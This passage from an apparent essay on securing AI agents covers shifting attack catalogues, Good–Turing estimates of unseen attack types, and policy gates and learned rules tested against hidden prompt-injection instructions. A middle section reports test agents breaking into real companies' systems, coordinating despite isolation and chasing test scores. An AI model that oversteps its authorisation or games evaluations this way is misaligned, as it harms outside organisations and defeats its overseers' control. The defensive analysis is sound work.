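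Other publishers also differ in how much they claim. OWASP describes its top ten risks for AI agents as a "clear starting point". Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) call Cisco's catalogue "comprehensive in scope" in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, but promise to update it as new threats emerge. The first version listed 19 attackers' objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. Chang and colleagues left out the exact steps of attacks because they thought these were too numerous and changeable to list. Their claim to be comprehensive therefore applies to classes of attack, and each class can contain any number of unrecorded attacks.

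Chang and colleagues also compared their catalogue with others on seven topics and gave it a "yes" on all seven, including systems with several agents and tools, where ATLAS got a "no". But a "yes" for a whole topic can't show how many threats within it are missing. The team planned to publish a separate list of threats to agents, and nine months later Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* announced a new class for failures of autonomous agents, with three techniques and eight subtechniques.

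The same update merged two of the original classes, jailbreaks and prompt injection (slipping instructions into a model's input to redirect it). Cisco found the distinction hard to apply, and expects five researchers sorting the hardest cases would give different answers. Detectors that had to separate the two classes also became less reliable. Both classes now come under "Goal Hijacking", but lower levels of the catalogue still record where the input came from and which defences apply.

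Elsewhere, maintainers have split classes, revived them or changed what they cover. In April, MITRE split ATT&CK's "Defense Evasion" into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment" (*Updates*, 2026). In October, it restored a technique for delivering malicious mobile apps that had last appeared nine versions earlier, in version 11 (*Updates*, 2026). Respan, a software company, reports that OWASP renamed "System Prompt Leakage" as "Hidden Context Exposure" and changed its scope in its 2026 list of risks for language model applications.

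These revisions can make a catalogue easier to use, but they complicate claims about coverage. Suppose an experimenter writes rules from prompt injections and tests them on jailbreaks. The same experiment counts as a test on a held-out class under Cisco's first version but not under the second, which puts both kinds of attack in one class. Similarly, when two classes are merged, a company with one rule per class could drop a rule and still report complete coverage.

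### Estimating what is missing

A record of attacks gives some indication of its own gaps. If it contains many types of attack that occurred only once, there are probably others still to come. If nearly every attack repeats an earlier one, new types are probably rare. The Good–Turing rule, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, turns this idea into an estimate. If N is the number of recorded attacks and n₁ is the number of types that appear exactly once, then

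chance that the next attack is of a new type ≈ n₁ / N.

If 30 of 200 recorded attacks are each the only one of their type, the estimate is 30/200, or 15%.

If we set aside one of the 200 attacks at random, there is a 15% chance that its type doesn't appear among the other 199, because 30 of the 200 attacks are the only ones of their type. The next attack should be about as likely to be of a new type if it comes from the same source as the others.

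More formally, suppose that attacks are independent and that type i always makes up a share pᵢ of them. Then

expected value of n₁ / N = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹

chance that the next attack is new = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ

The two sums differ only by a factor of (1 − pᵢ) in each term. This factor is close to 1 for rare types, and common types add almost nothing to either sum because they are almost certain to be in the record already.

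The estimate doesn't identify the missing types or give their number, so the 15% could be spread over 50 types or 5,000. The estimate also depends on what counts as a type, as the six attacks in the office assistant's catalogue show.

| What counts as a type | Types that appear once | Estimated chance that the next attack is new |
|---|---|---|
| A document-recipient pair | 6 | 100% |
| A recipient | 2 | 33% |
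| A kind of document | 0 | 0% |

Six attacks are too few for a serious estimate, but the estimate from a larger record also depends on how attacks are grouped into types. If the maintainers of the 200-attack record merged 20 of its 30 single types into 10 pairs, only 10 types would appear once, and the estimate would fall from 15% to 5%. A catalogue that lists each attack only once always gives an estimate of 100%. The rule therefore needs a log of incidents with the repeats left in. ATLAS isn't such a log, and it includes some techniques because researchers have shown that they work, even if no attacker has used them.

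### When attackers choose and victims don't report

The Good–Turing rule assumes that the next attack is drawn in the same way as the earlier ones. It therefore fails when attackers switch to something the rules don't cover, as does the earlier bound on how many attacks a learner needs. If a company blocks all the types it has recorded, the chance that the next attack is a new type may be close to 100% instead of 15%.

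Copying can make the estimate misleading too. Suppose somebody publishes instructions for a common attack and 200 amateurs try it. The record grows to 400 attacks but still has 30 types that appear only once, so the estimate falls to 7.5%. The amateurs' attempts are no guide to what a more inventive attacker will do. For a company that mostly faces amateurs, 7.5% may be a fair estimate of the chance that the next attack is of a new type, but the inventive attacker may do more damage.

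Uneven reporting causes a different problem, which OWASP encountered when it compiled its 2026 list for language model applications. It tested its experts' ranking against real incidents (OWASP, 2026). ReversingLabs, a security company, reports that the team collected 7,714 records and found 6,639 with enough detail to classify. The other 1,075 (14%) may include types of attack that aren't on any list, but the records are too sparse to tell. According to Respan, the experts' vote made up three-quarters of the final ranking and the incidents one quarter.

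Prompt injection ranked first, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would have missed the top ten if risks were ranked by incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to defend against prompt injection, so fewer clear cases reach public databases. This is plausible, but the figures would look the same if experts had overrated the risk. Incident counts can't show which explanation is right without data on how many attempts companies stopped and never reported.

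The vote matched the incidents better on other risks. Infosecurity Magazine reports a close match on the disclosure of sensitive information. In a comment OWASP published with its announcement, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says the match was clearest on "excessive agency", where an application does damage because it has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs.

Missing reports can raise or lower the Good–Turing estimate. If victims of the original 200 attacks had failed to recognise half of the 30 one-off attacks, and so never reported them, the record would contain 185 attacks, 15 of them one-offs, and the estimate would be about 8%. If victims had instead recognised every attack but not bothered to report 100 routine ones, the record would contain 100 attacks, 30 of them one-offs, and the estimate would be 30%. In both cases the rule estimates how likely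 the next *report* is to describe something new, which a company can't use to predict the next attack unless it knows who reports and why.

A company could avoid some of these problems by using complete logs of its own system over a short period. But it would still be counting only attacks, and agents can do serious harm when nobody attacks them.

### Agents that broke into real systems

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that the agents had been working on a cybersecurity test and that many had been given impossible tasks by mistake. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate, and about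 700 took part in the break-in.

The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the test would score them. METR quotes agents that recognised the break-in was outside their task but still took part.

The investigators had unusually good access, including about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and the reasoning those agents wrote down. The records were so long that the investigators used AI agents for much of the analysis, and they describe these agents as often unreliable. The numbers are therefore approximate, but the general account doesn't depend on exact counts.

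Anthropic's September 2026 assessment describes four other incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. In all four cases, the model was still trying to complete the exercise it had been given.

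In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target. In another, an internal research model stopped when it realised that its surroundings were real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abandon its task. Anthropic considers the Claude Mythos 5 incident the most worrying because the model continued despite considerable evidence that it was on the real internet.

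These agents attacked others while pursuing tasks that their own developers had assigned, and nobody was attacking the agents themselves. Even a complete catalogue of attacks on them would therefore have no natural entry for these incidents.

An analyst could still have described such an incident in advance by writing a misuse case with the agent as the misuser, much as Alexander treated bad weather as one. But someone would first have had to imagine an agent that attacks a stranger in order to finish a test.

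Anthropic also didn't state in any of the prompts which systems were in scope. It certainly didn't want its models to break into other companies, but it hadn't written this in the prompts, and attacks on the models would have been unlikely to reveal it.

### Adding the incidents to the catalogue

The obvious reply is that maintainers can catalogue such incidents once they have happened, and some of them already do. The list for agents that OWASP (2025) published in December, seven months before the Hugging Face incident, has an entry called "Rogue Agents" for misalignment, concealment and self-directed action. Cisco's new class divides failures without an attacker into three kinds:

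- Excessive agency is acting beyond the authority that the agent was given.
- Goal drift is replacing or adding to the assigned goal without an outside instruction.
- Reward hacking is pursuing the appearance of success, for example by gaming a score.

Cisco classifies the Hugging Face incident as reward hacking combined with excessive agency. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth.

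A record like this is useful because engineers can turn an incident into a test. Anthropic has added tests based on its incidents and found that its new monitors, which can block an agent's actions as they happen, reliably catch the same behaviour. In a simulated version of the most serious case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, so they might behave differently in a real one.

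A catalogue entry depends on an explanation of what went wrong, and the first explanation may be wrong. Anthropic published its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on 30 July. The Decoder's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in admitting its Claude models reached out of test* reports that Anthropic at first blamed operational errors, and thought that clear instructions about which systems were in scope might have prevented all three incidents. By September, Anthropic had concluded that its models were also at fault, for reading evidence in a biased way and for pursuing tasks recklessly.

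The two explanations lead to different rules. Clearer instructions might well have helped with Opus 4.7, which became much less likely to continue when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. Early reports of the Hugging Face incident described an attempt to steal the solutions to the test, but METR later found that the agents were mainly interested in how the scoring worked. A rule to protect the solutions would not have addressed their main motive.

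Someone also has to find the incidents. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of its models' work and found three. It later found the fourth, from January, in relevant records that the first search had left out. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others of similar severity. Few organisations that use agents could search on this scale, and many may not keep such detailed records.

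Cisco's distinction between failures with and without an outside influence can also be hard to apply. Cisco uses "Goal Hijacking" when a new direction comes from a user, an attacker, a document or a tool's response, and the new class when the agent changes course by itself. In the Hugging Face incident, agents gave each other work. METR traced assignments back to one coordinating agent in 9 of 30 randomly chosen cases. An agent that accepted an assignment had received outside instructions, although the group as a whole had not. The choice of class matters because Cisco argues that the two kinds of failure need different controls.

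Cataloguing an incident helps prevent the next one only if the two are similar. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release tests "did not anticipate" these incidents and thinks other gaps are likely to remain. It had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no intended solution within its scope. The new tests cover that combination, but many other combinations of circumstances are possible.

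Finally, like STRIDE's categories, the new classes depend on somebody else to define what the agent is authorised to do. Cisco's detailed specifications for its classes, which give examples on both sides of each boundary, should help people sort incidents consistently. But only the company that uses the office assistant can say who may see its contracts.

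## Adding direct statements and examples of wanted behaviour

Besides collecting attacks, the office assistant's designer could write down who may receive each kind of document, hand over a year of ordinary mail, or give examples of requests to grant and to refuse. All of this is evidence about the 54 pairs that the six attacks leave open, but it can contain human errors too.

### Refusing what nobody has approved

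In 1975, the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight principles for protecting information in computers. One, which they credited to a 1965 suggestion, is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion". According to Massacci's *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security*, security designers have always taken this to mean that a system should deny access by default.

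The principle reverses the outcome for unlisted cases. Suppose the office's designer tries to list all 20 allowed pairs but remembers only 15.

| Policy | Unlisted pairs | Wrongly permitted | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything except the 6 attacks | 54, all allowed | 34 | 0 |
| Refuse everything except the 15 remembered pairs | 45, all refused | 0 | 5 |

If the company then starts storing sickness notes, the assistant is allowed to send them to all 12 kinds of recipient under the list of attacks, but to none under the list of permissions.

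If the designer forgets to list something, the result is now a wrongful refusal instead of a wrongful permission. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred this kind of error partly because people notice it quickly. A journalist who is wrongly sent a contract probably won't complain, but an accountant who is refused the payroll file will, and the designer can then correct the list.

Massacci objects that refusing is safe only if the system is safe when it does nothing. Saltzer and Schroeder were mainly thinking of access to information, but software now also controls heating, cars and aircraft. In the Finnish city of Lappeenranta, an attack cut off a heating system's internet connection. The heaters kept restarting to reconnect until the heating shut down. People had to disconnect the system by hand, which would have been impossible if the software had refused manual control.

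The Friday report raises the same problem on a smaller scale. If the designer forgets to list it, the assistant won't send it.

### Compiling a written policy

Many companies already have written rules for their staff, and Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe a program that turns such a document into automatic checks on an agent's tool calls. It works in four steps:

1. Split the policy into clauses.
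2. Have a language model propose rules for each clause five times, using a fixed list of conditions that a person has prepared.
3. Check mechanically whether each proposed rule can work with the agent's tools, repair or reject the faulty ones, and keep those that most of the five attempts produced.
4. Save each surviving rule with the sentence it came from.

A gate then checks every tool call against these rules before the call runs. It uses only facts from the tools' results and the user's own messages, so the check is unaffected if a hidden instruction leads the agent to conclude that the user has approved a payment.

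The mechanical check is necessary because many proposed rules were unusable. It repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed rules for an airline's policy and 13% of those for a shop's. For example, the shop's policy required the agent to identify each customer at the start of a conversation. The language model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two for identifying customers, until the agent had identified the customer.

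Other mistakes produce rules that run but do the wrong thing. A telephone company's policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The resulting rule banned payment requests *while* a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying the rule on records of an agent without the gate. In runs where that agent had completed its task, the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests. Examples of successful work can therefore expose an error in a written rule.

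The researchers tested the finished rules on simulated customer service, using the benchmark's own policies, and measured violations with a separate set of hand-written rules. The share of the agent's changes to records, such as bookings, that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. With the gate, the airline agent made only a third as many changes but completed more tasks consistently, because many of the changes it no longer made would have spoiled the task.

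The gate starts from a written policy, but it allows any call that no rule covers. If the compiler misses a clause, that clause has no effect and produces no warning. In the shop, 21 of the 40 remaining violations involved two clauses that had never become rules.

The hand-written rules weren't a perfect standard either. The airline's policy bars customers from modifying basic economy flights but lets them upgrade the cabin if the flights stay the same. Both the compiled rule and the hand-written one blocked these upgrades. When Yu and colleagues replayed both sets of rules on the records of the unprotected airline agent, the hand-written rules matched all 228 of the compiled rules' refusals. The mistake was found only when another language model checked a sample of refusals against the full policy.

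### Stopping attacks and stopping work

Yu and colleagues also tested the gate on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in material the agent reads. For example, a user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the file with the bill contains an instruction to send money to the attacker first. The table shows the results for agents running on Gemma 4 26B.

| Setting | Attack success without the gate | Attack success with it | Ordinary tasks completed without the gate | Ordinary tasks completed with it |
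|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Workplace messaging | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |
| Travel booking | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |

Four of the five attacks that succeeded in travel booking only required the agent to recommend something in its reply, and the gate doesn't check text.

The drop in ordinary tasks completed ranged from 5 to 76 percentage points, mostly because of one kind of rule. It allows payments, messages and similar actions only to targets the user has named or, in banking, to payees in the account's history. Bank customers usually pay someone who meets this condition. But in workplace messaging, a user may ask for a summary of an article a colleague posted, so the agent has to open a link it found in a message. An attacker's link reaches the agent in the same way, so the rule blocks both.

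For comparison, the rules that Wu and colleagues learned from attacks refused almost no ordinary programming tasks, but let through more than two in five attacks from a class missing from their catalogue. The benchmarks are too different to compare directly, but the results show that written rules don't necessarily refuse fewer ordinary tasks than rules learned from attacks.

In 8 of the 288 attacked banking runs, the agent responded to the hidden instructions by paying someone in the account's history instead of the attacker. AgentDojo didn't count these as successful attacks, and the written policy allows payments to known payees. But the account holder hadn't asked for the payments. The gate enforced the policy correctly, but the policy didn't fully express what the account holder wanted.

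### When the same people know the policy and the attacks

AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote a page of rules for each setting. They raise the concern that people who know the attacks will naturally write rules that block them.

The researchers reply that the customer-service policies came from the benchmark, and that nobody wrote them with attacks in mind. In banking, three general rules covered nine different attack goals, so the researchers hadn't written one rule per attack. The rules still worked against an attacker who knew them and added false claims about approvals and known payees, although 7 of those 144 runs ended in a payment to a known payee. The same rules also worked for an agent running on Llama 3.3 70B.

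These replies only partly remove the worry. The customer-service results show that the compiler can enforce somebody else's policy, but nobody was attacking those agents. We would also expect three rules for nine attacks from a careful author who had read all nine and noticed what they had in common. The success with Llama shows that the rules don't depend on one model, but Yu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that the policy and the attacks were independent. They also concede that, outside banking, several clauses name the things the attacks target.

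The figure for ordinary banking tasks has a similar weakness. The original policy required a separate confirmation, which the benchmark's single-request tasks couldn't supply. Yu and colleagues dropped the requirement after seeing how it affected runs without attacks. A cleaner test would use policies written by people who had seen neither the attacks nor the ordinary tasks, much as a held-out attack class tests rules learned from a catalogue.

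### Learning from normal use

If nobody has written a policy, ordinary activity may show what it should be. *WAPP* (2026) applies this idea to web application firewalls, programs that check requests before they reach a website. Most of these firewalls look for signs of known attacks. WAPP instead learns what people normally enter in each field of a website, such as digits for a page number, and writes rules that block everything else. It tests each rule on both attacks and legitimate requests before anyone enforces it.

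The researchers first tested 11 variants of known attacks against a widely used set of signatures to find ones it would miss, and five got through. They then tried each of the five in both a search box, which normally contained letters, digits and spaces, and a page-number field. WAPP's rules blocked all ten attempts and allowed two harmless entries, "apple juice" and "2".

The rules could reject all ten attacks without recognising them as attacks, because each contained characters that didn't belong in the field, such as quotation marks or slashes. Describing what is wanted has this advantage, but two harmless entries chosen to fit the rules are a very small test of wrongful refusals.

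In larger tests, the results depended heavily on the field. The researchers compared WAPP's statistical method with Qwen3.5-27B, a language model that wrote rules from the same data. They tried ten attacks and 50 legitimate entries on each field. The table shows four of the fields.

| Field | Attacks allowed, statistical rules | Legitimate entries refused, statistical rules | Attacks allowed, language model's rules | Legitimate entries refused, language model's rules |
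|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login email | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Search box | 0% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Username | 0% | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Comment | 0% | 78% | 20% | 26% |

The statistical method allows a special character only if it appears in at least 90% of the entries it learned from. In the comments, only the space was that common. Full stops appeared in 73% and commas in 47%, so the rule blocked "Great product, arrived on time!" An operator can add characters by hand, but then a person is again stating what is wanted, one character at a time. Allowing the full stop let "Great product. Thanks" through and still blocked an attack that needed a slash.

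### When the examples are contaminated

WAPP has such a strict threshold because live traffic can include attacks that nobody detected. The researchers mixed attacks that had already passed the firewall into 990 ordinary requests. Without the threshold and other safeguards, a few attacks were enough to ruin the rule for a username field.

| Share of malicious requests | Approximate number | Test attacks that the learned rule allowed |
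|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.2% | 2 | 17% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 50% |
| 1% | 10 | 100% |

Throughout the main test, the rule accepted all 15 legitimate usernames that the researchers tried. Nobody would have complained, so the company would have had no warning that the rule had stopped working.

WAPP's safeguards use clues such as earlier firewall warnings, how many sources sent similar requests, and how long the requests continued. On artificial traffic with 1,080 clean and 116 malicious records, using seven of these clues together cut the share of attacks allowed from 35% to 9%. A score that also counts how many rules accept at least one attack rose from 53% to 90%.

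However, safeguards can also block legitimate input. With WAPP's default safeguards, the username rule no longer let any attacks through, even when 10% of the traffic was malicious, but it rejected 12 of the 15 legitimate usernames. The comment rule rejected every legitimate comment.

The same trade-off would arise in the office. Suppose a year of mail contains one payroll file sent to the outside accountant, and three contracts that a careless employee sent to customers by mistake. A learner that allows any pair of file type and recipient it has seen will permit both. If it requires at least two examples, it will block the payroll file and permit the contracts, and if it requires four, it will block both. No threshold gives the right answer, because how often something happens doesn't show whether the designer wanted it.

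A written rule can have the same weakness if it refers to past behaviour. Yu and colleagues warn that an attacker could send money to a victim's account, appear in its history, and so become a known payee. AgentDojo's attackers cannot create such records, so the 0% result doesn't cover this trick. It would help to require that the account holder has paid the person before, rather than only received money from them.

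### Wanted and unwanted scenarios together

Requirements engineers have studied how to infer rules from examples of wanted and unwanted behaviour. The examples are scenarios, short sequences of events that a future user of the system can describe without formal notation. In *Inferring declarative requirements specifications from operational scenarios*, van Lamsweerde and Willemet (1998) use these scenarios to infer general goals, which must cover every wanted scenario and exclude every unwanted one.

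*Generating Annotated Behavior Models from End-User Scenarios* (Damas, Lambeau and colleagues, 2005) instead uses wanted and unwanted scenarios to infer a model of everything the system may do. In its train example, a wanted scenario is that the controller starts the train, a passenger presses the alarm, and the controller stops the train and then opens the doors. An unwanted scenario is an acceptable series of events followed by an event that must not come next. For example, the controller may start the train but must not open the doors immediately afterwards.

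The tool starts with a model that allows only the wanted scenarios. It generalises by treating different points in those scenarios as the same state. If the train is in the same state before its first departure and after a later stop, whatever may follow one may also follow the other. Merging states can only add to what the model allows, so the tool needs the unwanted scenarios to keep the model from allowing too much. It also makes up new scenarios and asks the user whether they are acceptable.

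Wanted scenarios show what must remain possible, while unwanted ones limit how far to generalise. Damas and colleagues cite Gold's work to support the need for both. In the office example, a single case of the accountant receiving a payroll file would show that a blanket ban on those files is a mistake, which no further attacks could reveal.

Examples don't settle the cases they leave out. If the designer listed all 20 allowed pairs next to the six attacks, the other 34 pairs would still be open, and 2³⁴ policies (about 17 billion) would fit the examples. Refusing every pair not listed as allowed would give the right verdict on all 34, but only because the list of allowed pairs happened to be complete. The attacks then wouldn't be needed to reach the verdicts, although they could still reveal a mistake in the list.

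The questions are the most useful part of this approach because they involve the designer again. The tool could, for example, prompt the designer to say whether the board may see payroll files, though the answer might be wrong or a decision made on the spot. *The QSM Algorithm and Its Application to Software Behavior Model Induction* (Dupont, Lambeau and colleagues, 2008) developed the questioning method further.

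Scenarios are still weak evidence of duties. A wanted scenario in which the assistant sends the Friday report shows that it may do so, not that it must do so every week. *Learning Operational Requirements from Goal Models* (2009) therefore starts from stated goals as well as scenarios, so somebody has to state the goals first, as with misuse cases. The engineer also has to develop the scenarios and choose among suggested repairs.

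### Mistakes in direct statements

The simplest direct statement of wanted behaviour is a rule for what a tool may do with its data. Some agents rely on a manifest for each tool that lists what the tool reads and where its output may go. For example, a tool that searches a private database might be allowed to show results to the user but not to send them over the internet. *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability* (Karunanithi, 2026) studied how often language models get these manifests wrong. In that title, "catalog" means a set of tools, not a list of attacks.

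In a preliminary test, 15 models wrote manifests for 19 tools that read sensitive data, first from a description of each tool and then from the description and the organisation's exact policy.

| Mistake | Description only | With the written policy |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed at least one destination that it should have banned | 182 of 285 | 99 of 285 |
| Left out at least one destination that it should have allowed | 114 of 285 | 28 of 285 |

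The written policy made models less likely both to allow banned destinations and to leave out allowed ones. A longer list of attacks can't be relied on to reduce both mistakes. With the policy, the three strongest models no longer allowed any banned destinations, although they left out an allowed one in 3 of 57 cases.

Karunanithi then used 114 real tools from four services and judged the models against rules written by human experts. Of these tools, 93 return restricted data. The models wrongly allowed such data to go to any network in 11.3% of cases when they had only descriptions, and in 12.5% when they also had a policy. The policy didn't help on average here, but two small models made 155 of the 175 mistakes with it, and the three strongest made one between them.

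An error rate of about 12% sounds tolerable, since the manifests stop about 88% of attacks. But an attacker needs only one opening. If S sensitive tools each have an independent chance p of a wrong manifest, the chance that all of them are right is (1 − p)^S, so

chance of at least one opening = 1 − (1 − p)^S.

With p = 0.12 and 10 sensitive tools, this is 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or about 72%. The manifests would still stop 88% of attacks on average, so the usual measure would not reveal the problem. To steal anything, an attacker still has to find an opening and get the agent to use it.

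For all 93 restricted tools, the formula gives an almost 100% chance of at least one opening. But 9 of the 15 models left an opening when they had only descriptions, and 6 did when they had the policy. The formula overstates the risk because mistakes aren't independent. A model that gets one tool wrong tends to get others wrong, so most of the mistakes are in a few sets of manifests. At the measured error rates, 9 of 15 sets would have an opening if each contained about eight independent decisions, and 6 would if each contained about four.

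Clustering makes an opening less likely, but a careless author then leaves more openings. Even a strong model that had the policy, and whose manifests stopped 92 of 93 attacks, left its set of tools open through its one mistake. Karunanithi suggests having several people or models write manifests for the same tools, to measure how much their mistakes cluster. Comparing the manifests could also expose individual errors, but not those that everyone makes, such as the ban on cabin upgrades in both sets of airline rules.
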